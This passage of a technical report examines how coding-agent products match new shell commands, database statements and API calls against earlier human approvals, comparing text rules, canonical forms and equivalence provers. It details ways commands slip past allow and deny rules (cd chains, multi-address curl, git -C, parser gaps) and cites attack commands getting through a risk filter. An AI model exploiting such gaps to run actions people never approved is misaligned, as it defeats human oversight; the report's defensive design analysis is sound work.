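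Claude Code also checks deny rules before ask and allow rules, so a specific allow rule can't make an exception to a general deny rule.

Even so, a deny rule covers only the forms of a command that match its pattern. Anthropic warns that the rule may not match the same program started in a different way, and that it is not a security boundary around the program. The `sudo` manual calls its exclusions "advisory at best" because users can easily get around them. There are endless ways to write a command with a given effect, so a list of forbidden texts will always have gaps. A list of permitted texts has gaps too, but a command missing from that list leads to a prompt. This is a good reason to prefer allow rules, and it means the first view works much better for reusing approvals than for enforcing prohibitions.

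### The same words in other products

Codex compares lists of arguments instead of strings. The rule `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches any command whose first three words are `gh pr view`, which displays a pull request (a proposed change to a project) on GitHub. The rule doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, though that command also only displays a pull request. Codex splits a compound command only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the command contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats the entire script as a single command, so a rule for one of its parts won't match. Codex splits fewer kinds of compound command than Claude Code does, so its users presumably get more prompts.

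The code editor Zed matches commands against regular expressions. Zed's *Tool Permissions* explains that the editor checks each part of a chained command and offers to store a pattern only when it can extract a safe one. Zed also blocks recursive deletion of the home folder, the current folder and a few others, whatever the order of the options, and no setting can turn this off. But its sample rules approve any command that starts with `git branch`, which normally lists branches but deletes them when given an extra option.

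Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, compares whole words when it matches a command to an approved prefix. According to JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist*, the prefix `git` covers `git push` but not the separate program `git-annex`. Junie also checks commands nested inside other commands at any depth, and it always asks the user before running a multi-line command.

These products can also apply the same pair of rules differently. Suppose one rule allows every command that starts with `npm`, and another requires a prompt before `npm install`. Claude Code, Codex and Zed all prompt the user, because they apply the more restrictive rule. Junie applies whichever matching rule comes first in the file, so if the general rule is above the specific one, `npm install` runs without a prompt.

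A rule can be even harder to interpret when the product ignores part of it. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026) points out that Copilot CLI considers only the first subcommand of `gh`. A rule for `gh pr create`, which opens a pull request, therefore doesn't limit the agent to opening pull requests, and approval for `gh pr` also covers merging and closing them. Copilot CLI also compares PowerShell commands as typed, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem`, which lists a folder, doesn't cover all of its aliases. Claude Code translates common aliases before comparing commands, which is a small step towards the canonical forms of the second view.

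A user can understand the words of a rule and still not know which commands it covers, because that depends on the product. In *How does command allowlist/denylist really work?*, a thread on the forum of the coding editor Cursor, one user had allowed `grep` but was still asked to approve a `grep` search. The search text contained a vertical bar, which the matcher may have treated as a pipe, but the user had no way to tell. Another had allowed `git` but was still asked to approve `git log`. These are a few complaints about one product, and Cursor may have changed its matcher since.

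### The six later actions

Suppose approving `rm -rf build` created a stored rule. The table applies Claude Code's documented matching to the six later actions, first with an exact rule and then with a pattern that allows further arguments.

| Later action | Does the approval cover it? | Exact rule `rm -rf build` | Pattern `rm -rf build *` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r -f ./build` | yes | asks (false mismatch) | asks (false mismatch) |
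| `rm -rf build`, in another directory | no | runs (false match) | runs (false match) |
| `find build -delete` | yes, while `build` exists | asks (false mismatch) | asks (false mismatch) |
| `rm -rf build dist` | no | asks (correct) | runs (false match) |
| `rm -rf build/cache` | yes | asks (false mismatch) | asks (false mismatch) |
| `npm run clean` | yes, while the script stays as it is | asks (false mismatch) | asks (false mismatch) |

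The exact rule gets one of the six right, and the pattern rule gets none. The six actions were chosen to be awkward, so these results don't estimate how often either rule would fail in practice. The command an agent most often tries to run after `rm -rf build` may well be the same command in the same folder, and both rules handle that correctly.

Four of the exact rule's five errors are needless prompts, as the first view predicts. The pattern makes the same four errors and adds a false match, so matching more commands doesn't help in this example. Removing the space to give `rm -rf build*` would make the rule match `rm -rf build/cache`, but it would also match the command to delete a folder called `build-scripts`.

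The false match in the second row is a bigger problem for this view, because no stricter text comparison can remove it. The agent doesn't need to start in the other directory. If it proposes `cd packages/api && rm -rf build`, Claude Code checks the two parts separately. The first is read-only and the second matches the rule, but the first determines which folder the second deletes. The documentation lists exceptions for `cd` followed by `git` and for some redirections, but none for `cd` followed by `rm`. Storing the working directory with the rule, as `sudo` can, would fix this error, but the rule would then include some state as well as the text the person saw.

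### One rule, both errors

Anthropic gives `curl http://github.com/ *` as an example of a fragile rule. The rule is meant to limit `curl`, which fetches data from web addresses, to GitHub.

Many harmless commands don't match the rule. `curl -X GET http://github.com/...` puts an option before the address, `curl https://github.com/...` uses the encrypted protocol, which is the usual one today, and some commands store the address in a variable first. The space before the asterisk excludes far more, because it requires a space right after `http://github.com/`, so the rule covers GitHub's front page and hardly any other page on the site. A person skimming the rule would probably not notice this.

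The same rule also matches commands it was meant to prevent. `curl` accepts several addresses in one command, and the asterisk stands for any text, so a command that fetches GitHub's front page and then a page from an unrelated site fits the pattern.

Anthropic recommends blocking `curl` and similar programs and giving the agent a separate tool for fetching pages. A rule for that tool names a domain, which Claude Code compares with the host name in the requested address. This works better because Claude Code no longer has to find the destination in a line of shell text. Text rules work best when the text has a single field that determines the effect that matters, and shell commands rarely have that form.

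### Convenience and enforcement

Critics of text matching object that a command's text poorly represents its effects. But fixing a false mismatch can create a false match. The makers of runok, a separate rule checker for coding agents, complain that Claude Code's rule `git commit *` fails to match `git -C /path commit`. Their tool accepts the extra option, but `-C` makes `git` work in another folder, so the repaired rule approves commits to any repository on the machine. The original mismatch was an error only if the person meant to approve commits everywhere rather than just in the current project.

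The companies that make these products largely accept the objection. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Cursor describes its allowlist similarly. The companies say that rules exist to save people from routine prompts, while a sandbox should handle enforcement, since it restricts a command however it is written.

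This is a reasonable division of labour, but it protects the user from a false match only if the sandbox still applies when a rule matches. In Codex, a command that matches an allow rule runs outside the sandbox. One way to keep that risk small is to allow only commands that inspect things, as in the sample allow rules that OpenAI (2026) published from its own use of Codex. These include `gh pr view` and `kubectl get`, which displays the state of a server cluster. A false match on such a rule would usually reveal information without changing anything.

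An ordinary sandbox would also fail to prevent the false match in the second row of the table. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's sandbox by default lets the agent write anywhere in the current project, apart from a few protected folders. It would therefore let `rm -rf build` delete handwritten scripts in another package's `build` folder.

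## Second view: rewrite actions into a standard form and compare those

`rm -r -f ./build` and `rm -rf build` differ only in spelling, but a matcher that compares text treats them as different commands and asks the person again. On the second view, a program should rewrite each action into a standard form before comparing them. If both commands become `rm -f -r /shop/build`, where `/shop` is the project folder, approval of one covers the other.

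The case for this view is that most of the variation in agents' commands doesn't change what the person agreed to. A model may write options in a different order, put quotes around a path or spell out an argument it left out last time. Most of the calls that the strict rule rejected in Pochampally's benchmark were variants like these.

Internet software has long compared names by converting both to a standard form and checking that the results are identical. Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, describes this method, called canonicalization, as perhaps the most common. It is also fast, because a program can store a hash (a short code computed from a text) for every approved form and look up a new action among thousands of them in one step.

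The approval prompt can also show the canonical form. `rm -f -r /shop/build` gives the folder's full path, which `rm -rf build` doesn't, and the person then approves the text that the matcher will later compare. This answers much of the first view's objection that people shouldn't be bound by claims about consequences they never saw.

### What a rewrite must preserve

Write $C(a)$ for the canonical form of action $a$. Two actions with different effects must never get the same form. In symbols, for all actions $a$ and $b$,

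$$C(a) = C(b) \;\Rightarrow\; E(a, s) = E(b, s) \text{ in every state } s.$$

The matcher is sound if actions with the same form always have the same effects, and complete if actions with the same effects always get the same form. No program can compute forms that make it both sound and complete for arbitrary commands, because comparing two forms would then decide whether the commands are equivalent, which is undecidable.

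Soundness alone is achievable, and designers can check it one rule at a time. If every rewriting rule turns an action into an equivalent one, then $a$ is equivalent to $C(a)$ and $b$ is equivalent to $C(b)$, so $a$ and $b$ are equivalent whenever $C(a)$ and $C(b)$ are identical. A wrong rule can let an unapproved action run, while a missing rule only causes a needless prompt, so it makes sense to start with a few rules and add others slowly.

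Thaler points out that when a match grants a privilege, a false match is a worse error than a missed one. A canonical form designed for a blocklist may therefore merge too many actions to be safe for approvals.

Every program involved also has to interpret the action in the same way. In one of Thaler's hypothetical examples, one company's program ignores part of a web address that another company's program uses, so an employee gets into a colleague's account. With shell commands, the matcher parses the text to check it and the shell parses it again to run it. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 vulnerability in which gaps in Claude Code's parsing let commands get past its read-only check. One way to avoid the second parse is to run the canonical form instead of the original text, passing the program's name and arguments directly to the operating system. This works for simple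 commands, but a script with loops and variables still needs a shell.

### Shell commands, step by step

A canonicalizer for shell commands starts by parsing the text into a syntax tree, which records the program, its arguments and the operators that join commands. Parsing removes extra spaces between words but keeps spaces inside a quoted file name. It needs almost no state. The main exception is an alias, a user-defined abbreviation that can make `rm` run something else.

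The canonicalizer can standardize quoting without using any state. `rm -rf "build"` and `rm -rf 'build'` both mean `rm -rf build`, so it can remove the quotation marks, but it must record which characters they protected. Without quotes, `*.log` stands for every file whose name ends in `.log`, while `'*.log'` refers to a single file with the literal name `*.log`. The shell also replaces `$DIR` with the variable's value inside double quotes but not inside single quotes.

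To put options in a standard order, the canonicalizer needs rules for how each program interprets them. `rm` treats `-rf`, `-fr` and `-r -f` alike, but if a command contains both `-f` and `-i`, which prompts before each deletion, the later one wins. Order matters even more for `find`, which applies its tests and actions from left to right. `find build -name '*.o' -delete` deletes only files whose names end in `.o`, but `find build -delete -name '*.o'` deletes the whole directory. A canonicalizer that sorted these options alphabetically would give both commands the same form.

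The installed version of a command can matter too. On most Linux systems, `rm build -rf` means the same as `rm -rf build`. On a Mac, `rm` stops looking for options after the first file name, so it treats `-rf` as another file to delete. The operating system is therefore part of the state here.

Resolving paths depends much more on state. Turning `build` into `/shop/build` requires knowing the working directory. Shortening `packages/../build` to `build` requires checking the disk, because `packages` may be a symbolic link to a folder elsewhere, in which case `..` leads to that folder's parent.

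A path that is itself a link causes a further problem. If `build` is a link to `/data/build`, `rm -rf build` removes the link but not the folder. A canonicalizer that follows the link gives this command the same form as `rm -rf /data/build`, which deletes the folder. But following the link is correct for a command that writes to a file, because the write changes the target, so the right rule again depends on the program.

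The last step is expansion, in which the shell replaces parts of a command with their values. Expanding `$HOME/shop` requires the value of an environment variable, and expanding `*.log` requires a list of the files in the folder. Expanding `$(date +%F)`, which inserts today's date, requires running another program. A matcher can't safely run arbitrary programs to check whether a command needs approval, so commands with this kind of substitution should go to the person for approval.

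Expansion also requires choosing between a narrow and a wide reading of an approval. If the canonical form of `rm *.log` lists the files that match today, the approval covers only those files, whereas keeping the asterisk extends it to whatever matches later.

The table shows how this procedure treats the six later actions after `rm -rf build` is approved in `/shop`. The standard form of the approved command is `rm -f -r /shop/build`.

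| Later action | Canonical form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -r -f ./build` | `rm -f -r /shop/build` | runs (correct) |
| `rm -rf build`, in `/shop/api` | `rm -f -r /shop/api/build` | asks (correct) |
| `find build -delete` | `find /shop/build -delete` | asks (false mismatch) |
| `rm -rf build dist` | `rm -f -r /shop/build /shop/dist` | asks (correct) |
| `rm -rf build/cache` | `rm -f -r /shop/build/cache` | asks (false mismatch) |
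| `npm run clean` | `npm run clean`, in `/shop` | asks (false mismatch) |

Three of the six results are correct, compared with one for Claude Code's exact rule, and there are no false matches. The improvement in the second row comes entirely from adding the working directory.

Some of the remaining mismatches are fixable. Because the form separates the operation from its paths, the matcher can test for containment and accept `rm -rf build/cache`, as long as `build` is a real folder, not a link. For `npm run clean`, it could substitute the command from `package.json`, along with any "pre" and "post" scripts. `find build -delete` is harder because someone would have to write a rule relating `find` to `rm`, and that rule would be wrong if the exit code counts as an effect.

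### CARE: canonical forms in a risk filter

CARE, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, screens each shell command an agent proposes before the command runs. Its canonicalizer rewrites the command into a standard form by applying a fixed series of changes in one pass. It removes wrappers such as a shell that only starts another shell, standardises quotation marks and escape characters, and undoes simple obfuscation. The canonicalizer runs no other program, and it keeps the original command alongside the rewritten one so that later checks can use both.

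CARE then parses the result and computes four scores between 0 and 1: how risky this kind of command is, how sensitive its paths are, whether it matches any of 139 known risky patterns, and whether its structure is suspicious. To resolve paths, it needs the project folder, the user's home folder and read-only access to the disk. The total is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.3 for each of the first three scores and 0.1 for the last. CARE allows a command if its total is below 0.15 and blocks it if the total is 0.35 or above. For totals in between, it blocks the command if some of the evidence is strong, and otherwise asks a language model. A command that scores 0.60 for its kind and zero for everything else totals 0.18, so it would normally go to the model.

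On a test set of 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, CARE blocked 76% of the dangerous ones and 0.9% of the safe ones, taking 2.3 milliseconds on average. Without the language model, it took 0.34 milliseconds and blocked 1.8% of the safe commands. That time includes scoring as well as rewriting, so canonical forms are fast enough to use.

The tests give less evidence of how much the rewriting itself helps. Liu and colleagues removed the later checks one at a time and measured F1, a score that combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of blocked commands that were dangerous. F1 fell from 85% to 68% without the path check, but only to 83% without the syntax tree and structure check. They also tested 250 disguised versions of dangerous commands. Without the model, CARE did best on extra wrappers and altered spacing and worst on encoded text.

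Standard spelling doesn't help when the filter fails to detect a command's harm however the command is written. In another test, Liu and colleagues ran 600 attack commands, written by a language model, in an isolated environment. With no filter, 75% succeeded. When CARE ran without its own language model, 37% got through and succeeded. The figure was 53% when CARE used the model, which sometimes let through commands that the scores had flagged.

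CARE's canonical form would need changes before it could be used to match approvals. In a filter that looks for danger, treating a harmless command like a dangerous one mostly causes needless blocks. Such a filter can reasonably follow every symbolic link to check whether a command might reach a sensitive file. In an approval matcher, the same step would falsely match deleting a link with deleting the folder behind it.

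### Database statements and the constants in them

Databases already compute canonical forms of the statements they receive, but they use them to collect performance statistics. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, the `pg_stat_statements` module records how often each kind of statement runs and how long it takes. A shop's software might send `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` and then thousands of similar statements with other numbers. To avoid a separate entry for each, the module parses the statement, ignores the constants and computes a fingerprint from what remains. It displays the group as `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = $1`, where `$1` stands for any value.

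"Delete order 7" and "delete order 8" therefore have the same fingerprint. This works for statistics because the database does the same work for both, so an administrator looking for slow statements has no reason to distinguish them. But a person who agreed to delete order 7 has not agreed to delete order 8, so a matcher that reused the fingerprint would make a false match. The constants can also determine how much a statement deletes. `WHERE total < 10` might delete a few test orders, while `WHERE total < 1000000` might delete nearly every order in the shop.

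Since version 18, PostgreSQL has given the same fingerprint to even more statements. The fingerprint ignores the length of a list of constants, so deleting two listed orders and deleting two thousand can share a fingerprint. It also ignores which schema (a named group of tables) a table belongs to, so a statement about `orders` in a test schema can share a fingerprint with one about the real `orders`. Both changes make the statistics easier to read but would be dangerous in an approval matcher.

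A canonical form for approvals should keep every constant and remove only differences that the database ignores, such as line breaks and the capitalisation of keywords. The capitalisation of table names can matter, though. PostgreSQL converts them to lower case unless they are in quotation marks, so `Orders` and `orders` are the same table but `"Orders"` is a different one. The order of conditions joined by "and" doesn't affect which rows qualify, so the canonicalizer can sort them. To add the schema to a table name, it needs the search path, a setting that determines where PostgreSQL looks for a table, like the working directory in a shell. The provers in the third view handle queries that are built differently but select the same rows.

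Even if the canonical form keeps the constants, it doesn't determine which rows a statement affects. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled'` has the same form every day but deletes different orders, so treating two runs as equivalent because their forms match means accepting the wide reading.

Sometimes a person does want to approve the whole group, such as when an agent is clearing hundreds of test orders one at a time. The prompt could then show the statement with a blank in place of the number, and perhaps a permitted range. This would be a stored pattern like `npm test *`, but safer, because the blank takes exactly one value while the asterisk can stand for any number of further arguments.

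### API calls

Most API calls carry their arguments in JSON, a text format for named values and lists. The same call can be written in many ways, because the order of the names and the spacing between items don't change what the data means. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, RFC 8785) defines one standard way to write JSON data so that programs can hash or digitally sign it. It removes the space between items, writes every number in a fixed format and sorts the names alphabetically at every level. For example, `{"to": "supplier", "amount": 200.00}` becomes `{"amount":200,"to":"supplier"}`.

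The scheme preserves most other differences. It keeps every character of a text, including spaces, and the order of lists, because that order might matter. It also treats two encodings of the same accented letter as different. A matcher based on it will prompt again when an agent reorders a list of labels, but it won't treat two messages with different wording as the same.

Long numbers are dangerous because the scheme stores numbers in double precision, a format that can't represent every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,991. It rounds the account number 9007199254740993, for example, to 9007199254740992, which could be someone else's account. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require programs to send such numbers as text. A matcher that ignored this requirement could apply an approval for one account to another.

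When an action omits arguments, comparing it with another requires knowing the defaults, which aren't in the JSON. Suppose a service emails the customer about a cancelled order unless told not to. Then `{"order":7}` and `{"order":7,"notify":true}` have the same effect, but you can learn this only from the service's documentation, and the company can change the default at any time. A good remedy is to fill in the defaults before asking for approval and then send the completed request. The person approving it sees that the customer will get an email, and a later change to the default doesn't affect the request.

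A canonicalizer can't always safely drop empty values. Under JSON Merge Patch, a common convention for updating records, `{"phone":null}` deletes a phone number, while a request that omits the phone number leaves it unchanged.

Each call also has a web address. *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter, 2005), the internet standard known as RFC 3986, describes how to compare addresses. Its stated aim is also the right one for approvals, to "minimize false negatives while strictly avoiding false positives". In this report's terms, a comparison must strictly avoid false matches, then make as few false mismatches as possible. Some false mismatches are unavoidable. In the standard's example, someone who owns two domain names serves the same page from both, and nobody can tell from the addresses alone that the pages are the same.

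The rules therefore limit what a program may rewrite. It may convert the domain name to lower case, because capital letters make no difference there, but not the path, because a server may treat `/Orders` and `/orders` as different pages. It may replace the code `%7E` with the character it stands for, `~`, but not `%2F` with a slash, because a slash separates the parts of a path. *How to Compare Uniform Resource Identifiers*, an earlier document from Textuality, orders such methods by how much processing they take. Each method leaves fewer false mismatches than the one before it, but none eliminates them all.

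Avoiding false matches isn't the right priority for every use. In a draft about addresses with non-English characters, Masinter gives the example of cache invalidation, in which a program discards stored copies of a page that has changed. A false match there only discards a copy that was still good, but a false mismatch leaves an outdated copy in use.

Finally, the canonical form must include the HTTP method, the word at the start of a web request that names the operation. `GET /orders/7` retrieves an order and `DELETE /orders/7` removes it. The current HTTP standard, RFC 9110, defines a method as safe if the client is only asking to read something, as with GET. All safe methods are idempotent, and so are DELETE and PUT, which creates or replaces a record.

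These categories help a matcher decide when a repeated request needs a new approval. However, they describe how a service should behave, and a badly designed service may delete a record in response to a GET request. Repeating an idempotent request can also do harm if something else has changed in the meantime. Suppose an agent uses PUT to set a customer's address and the customer then corrects it. If the agent repeats its request, it restores the old address. For a POST request that makes a payment, the canonical form should include the idempotency key, so that only a retry matches the original request.

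### One effect, several routes

An agent may be able to share a document by clicking a button, typing a command or calling an API. These actions have no text in common, so standardising their spelling can't make them match. Several 2026 systems instead translate each action into an effect tuple, a fixed list of fields that describes the intended change.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, January 2026) proposes rewriting each action as a tuple of seven fields: who is acting, the system they are acting on, the operation, the resource, its parameters, how far the impact reaches, and the context. In one example, an agent proposes the same deployment of a payments service in three ways: as an English sentence, as a call to a tool named `deploy`, and as a call with the action `release`. All three get the same tuple and the same hash. In Fatmi's benchmark, the median rewrite took 0.42 milliseconds.

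In another of Fatmi's examples, three requests to send an email get the same canonical form. Two differ only in the order of their fields. The third has the body "ok" followed by a space, and an extra field with an empty value. The canonicalizer drops the space and the extra field, so approval of the first email also covers the third.

Few people would want another prompt because of that space, but the recipient does get a slightly different message. The JSON scheme of Rundgren and colleagues would keep the two emails distinct. A final space can matter elsewhere. In Markdown, a simple formatting language, two spaces at the end of a line create a line break, and in a password a space counts as a character. Whoever writes the rule that removes the space is making a policy choice about which effects count. Treating `release` as another word for `deploy` is a larger choice of the same kind, since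 in some companies a release also makes a new version available to customers.

Fatmi requires that actions with the same effects always get the same form, and also remarks that any change in meaning produces a different form. No program can satisfy both conditions for arbitrary shell commands. The evidence also mostly concerns missed matches, which are less dangerous than false ones. In one test, 10,000 variants of a request all produced a single hash, which shows that the canonicalizer merges variants. But a canonicalizer that gave every action the same form would also pass this test. A test for false matches would need to use pairs of similar actions with different effects and count how many pairs shared a form.

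Faramesh also uses the hash to prevent duplicates. When 64 processes sent the same action a million times in total, the action never ran twice. But if the agent needs to pay the same supplier the same amount twice, the tuple must contain something that distinguishes the payments, such as an invoice number, or the policy must allow the repetition.

The standard form can also include an action's origin. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses four fields: the capability the action needs, its target, its expected effect, and the document or message that most directly caused the agent to propose it. Sending a report to the same address would then have different forms depending on whether the user asked for it or a web page suggested it. A matcher that compared all four fields would request approval again even if the user had already approved an action with the same effect, which is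 justified if an attacker controls the web page.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) gives the most detailed proposal. Its tuple has ten fields, including the recipient, the quantity, the purpose and the system that finally carries out the change. The proposal covers 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document or granting access, and five kinds of interface: graphical windows, command lines, APIs, scripts and Model Context Protocol tools. This gives 60 routes, each with its own program for translating requests into tuples. Each program must fill in every default and reject any request with a missing field.

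Two actions match in a given state if they have the same tuple and their routes would make the same relevant changes in that state. Zhu and Wang then separate the policy decision from the permission to execute. If the policy allows an agent to share a repository through a window, it also allows the matching command. But the system issues each ticket for only one route, because the command may parse its arguments differently or have different defaults. An agent that presents the window's ticket on the command line loses that ticket and has to request a new one. Just before execution, the system translates the request again and checks that neither the tuple nor the relevant state has changed.

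An approval can therefore be reused without asking the person again, but the program still has to check the new route and the current state. Zhu and Wang tested a policy that skipped these checks and only compared tuples. It gave the right result in 1,440 of 1,732 scenarios (83%). It missed 96 cases in which the agent switched routes, 96 in which the state changed between approval and execution, and 100 in which the agent read confidential data and then sent it to an outsider. The full system got every scenario right. Zhu and Wang designed both the scenarios and the system, so the percentages mainly reflect how many scenarios of each type they included, but the three kinds of failure are realistic.

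Zhu and Wang's system avoids the hardest part of the problem because it receives requests with their fields already labelled and doesn't have to interpret free-form shell commands. They state that their method does not infer equivalence for arbitrary programs. Someone can write a translation in advance for a command that always does one thing, such as sharing a repository, but not for `npm run clean`, because its tuple would have to describe the effects of an arbitrary program.

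## Third view: prove that two actions have the same effect

On this view, an approval covers a later action if a program has proved that the later action does the same thing as the approved one, or less. The two texts can look very different. For example, `find build -delete` can match `rm -rf build`, and a database statement with five conditions can match one with two.

No prover can succeed on every pair of equivalent actions, but one may still succeed on most pairs that agents produce. It can also find matches that a canonical form misses, because a canonicalizer merges two spellings only if someone wrote a rule for that difference. Ding and colleagues give the example of two queries for students, one with the condition `age > 18` and the other with `age + 4 > 22`. Nobody is likely to write a rule for this, but any solver that can do arithmetic will find that the two conditions are equivalent.

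Research on proving equivalence is most advanced for SQL queries, which only read data. The same methods extend to statements that change data and, with more difficulty, to shell commands.

### Queries as counts

SQLution, the verifier that Ding and colleagues built, turns each query into a function that gives the number of times a row appears in the result. The two hotel queries from earlier both list the hotels with fewer than four stars, and the first then adds those that cost less than 500. Write $h(t)$ for the number of times row $t$ appears in the hotel table, and $[c]$ for 1 if condition $c$ holds and 0 if it doesn't. The two queries become

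$$f_1(t) = h(t)\,[\text{star} < 4] + h(t)\,[\text{price} < 500], \qquad f_2(t) = h(t)\,[\text{star} < 4].$$

The queries are equivalent if $f_1(t) = f_2(t)$ for every row and every table. SQLution uses an SMT solver to search for values that make them differ. Subtracting one function from the other leaves $h(t)\,[\text{price} < 500]$, so any hotel in the hotel table that costs less than 500 is a counterexample. The table shows the counts for four kinds of hotel, each appearing once in the hotel table.

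| Hotel | Times in first result | Times in second result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stars, price 400 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 stars, price 400 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 stars, price 600 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 stars, price 600 | 0 | 0 |

Older verifiers describe every row of every intermediate result separately. For this example their formula has 179 elements even if the table holds at most one row, while SQLution's has 26.

Counting rows also gives a test for containment. When an agent wants to delete the hotels that a query returns, the matcher can use the solver to look for a row that the new query returns and the approved one doesn't, so that $f_{\text{new}}(t) > 0$ and $f_{\text{approved}}(t) = 0$. If the person approved deleting the results of the first query, the approval also covers deleting the results of the second, because $f_1(t)$ is never smaller than $f_2(t)$ and so no such row exists. Approval to delete the second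 query's results doesn't cover the first's, because only the first query returns the five-star hotel at 400. For payments, where duplicates matter, the matcher has to compare the counts themselves.

The formula becomes harder to solve when a query returns only some of the columns. To count how often the number 7 appears among the students' ids, the function has to add up every possible row with that id, and there are infinitely many. SQLution makes the sum finite by limiting how many different rows each table may contain. The hotel formula has no such sum, so if the solver had found no solution to it, the two queries would have returned the same result on tables of every size.

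### Which answer an approval can rest on

*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) distinguishes provers that aim to cover every possible database, such as QED, SQLSolver and SPES, from those that check only databases up to a chosen size, such as Cosette and *VeriEQL* (2024). Polygon and SQLution also check only up to a limit.

SQLSolver uses the same counting functions as SQLution but handles the infinite sums by replacing the formula with a looser one, which has all the solutions of the original and possibly others. If the looser formula has no solution, the queries are equivalent on every database. If it has a solution, that solution may not satisfy the original formula, so the result is inconclusive.

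An approval matcher can rely on an answer of "equivalent" only if it comes from a sound prover like this one. The same answer from SQLution means only that it found no counterexample within its limit. It may not have finished searching, because complete verifiers return "equivalent" by default when they run out of time. That default does little harm when researchers are looking for bugs in a database system, but in an approval matcher it would let an action run because the comparison timed out.

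Ding and colleagues measured how much the limit matters, using 997 pairs of queries from Spider, a benchmark of English questions about databases. The queries in each pair are meant to answer the same question, but one was written by a language model and the other comes from the benchmark. The two queries are equivalent in 726 pairs and have different meanings in the other 271, or 27%.

| Different rows allowed per table | Non-equivalent pairs SQLution caught, of 271 | Missed |
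|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 80 |
| 2 | 257 | 14 |
| 3 | 265 | 6 |
| 4 | 269 | 2 |
| 10 | 271 | 0 |

Polygon caught 140 at a limit of four, and *VeriEQL* caught 81, mainly because they support fewer SQL features. SQLution is also fast, with a median time of 8 milliseconds on the Spider pairs that both it and Polygon could tell apart.

A matcher that accepted a pair whenever SQLution found no counterexample with four rows would have made 2 of 271 possible false matches. That rate is low for honest mistakes, which usually show up in tiny tables, but it is little evidence of how the matcher would handle statements designed to differ only on large tables. The bounded search is still worth running first because it quickly rejects most pairs that would waste a sound prover's time.

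### Proofs for tables of any size

One way to get sound proofs for more queries is to have a language model write them and a simple program check them. *Logos* (Ke, Li and Li 2027, published in August 2026 ahead of its journal volume) does this with Rocq, a proof assistant. In a proof assistant, people write mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a small core of the program, the kernel, checks every step. Logos translates the two queries into a fixed theorem, and the model has to prove either that they agree on every database or that they differ on a particular one. If the model makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof. A matcher could therefore use the result without relying on the model's judgement, though it would still depend on the translation from SQL into the theorem being correct.

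Ke and colleagues tested Logos on 389 pairs of queries from database optimizers, standard performance tests and real applications. Logos settled 86.9% of them, compared with 64.0% for SQLSolver. On queries where row order matters, Logos settled 73.1%, compared with 41.3% for the best older tool on those queries. Most programs that produce such pairs rewrite queries systematically to speed them up, so the success rate on an agent's statements could be higher or lower.

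One of the pairs comes from Discourse, a program for running online forums. The first query selects active users whose ids appear in the membership list of group 8861. The second joins the users table to the memberships table, pairing each user with each matching membership. If a user had two membership rows for the group, the second query would return that user twice. The queries are equivalent only because a uniqueness rule in the database allows one membership per user and group.

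Both queries also keep at most 20 rows without specifying an order. If 21 users qualify, the database may leave out any one of them, so each query has 21 possible results. Logos treats two queries as equivalent if they have the same possible results. This definition is reasonable but may be too weak for an approval. Suppose an agent deletes the accounts that its query returns. The proof shows only that the approved query could have selected the same 20 people. Someone who saw a list of 20 names before agreeing may find that an account not on the list was deleted. A matcher can avoid this by accepting row limits only when the query sorts the rows by something unique, such as the user's id.

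### Equivalence under stated facts

The Discourse rule is a fact about the data that a proof can use. Most provers accept only certain kinds of fact, such as that a column has no duplicates or that each order belongs to an existing customer. Gadgil and colleagues built SeQLean on another proof assistant, Lean, partly to remove this restriction. Users can state any property of the tables that Lean can express, and SeQLean then tries to prove that the queries are equivalent on all databases with that property.

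For example, suppose an order table has columns for the quantity, the price and the total. A person approved deleting orders with `total > 1000`, and the agent now proposes deleting those with `qty * price > 1000`. The two conditions read different columns, so they aren't equivalent in general, but they are if the total is always the quantity times the price. Gadgil and colleagues tested sixteen rewrites that depend on facts about the data, and six of them needed a fact that the usual fixed list can't express.

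SeQLean puts every assumption in the statement of the theorem. Given a list of candidate facts, it can also work out which ones a rewrite needs by finding a database on which the rewrite gives the wrong result without the fact. A matcher then has a short list of facts to check before reusing the approval.

Some of these facts are safe to rely on because the database enforces them. For example, a uniqueness rule can prevent a second membership row. Other facts, such as an order's total being equal to quantity times price, may be true of the current data without being enforced. If a sales clerk gives a discount on 12 items at 100 each and enters a total of 900, the new statement deletes that order and the approved one doesn't. Before relying on such a fact, the matcher would have to check that no row breaks it, then run the deletion in the same transaction, with a lock or similar guarantee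 that nobody changes the orders in between.

SeQLean can also prove that one result is contained in another. In one of its examples, the eligible voters in a constituency are among the people aged 18 or over. A person could therefore approve a broad action, such as deleting test accounts more than a year old, and the agent could delete any smaller group of accounts that SeQLean proves to be among them.

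A proof applies to the prover's model of the database, which may differ from the real database. SeQLean ignores duplicate rows, which is fine for deletions but not for payments. It also treats numbers with decimals as exact fractions. Under exact arithmetic, `a + b > 0.3` and `10*a + 10*b > 3` are equivalent. But databases often store such numbers in double precision, where 0.1 plus 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so a row with those two values meets the first condition but not the second. Logos models PostgreSQL's number types, including the exact decimals that well-designed systems use for money. This takes more work but suits approvals better.

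### Statements that change data

A query returns a table and changes nothing, while UPDATE and DELETE change a table and may return nothing. To apply a query prover to them, we can write each statement as a query for the table it leaves behind. Campbell, Arab and Glavic (2022), in *Efficient Answering of Historical What-if Queries*, define the statements this way. If $R$ is the table and $\theta$ is the condition in the statement, then

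$$\text{DELETE}(R) = \{\,t \in R : \text{not } \theta(t)\,\},$$

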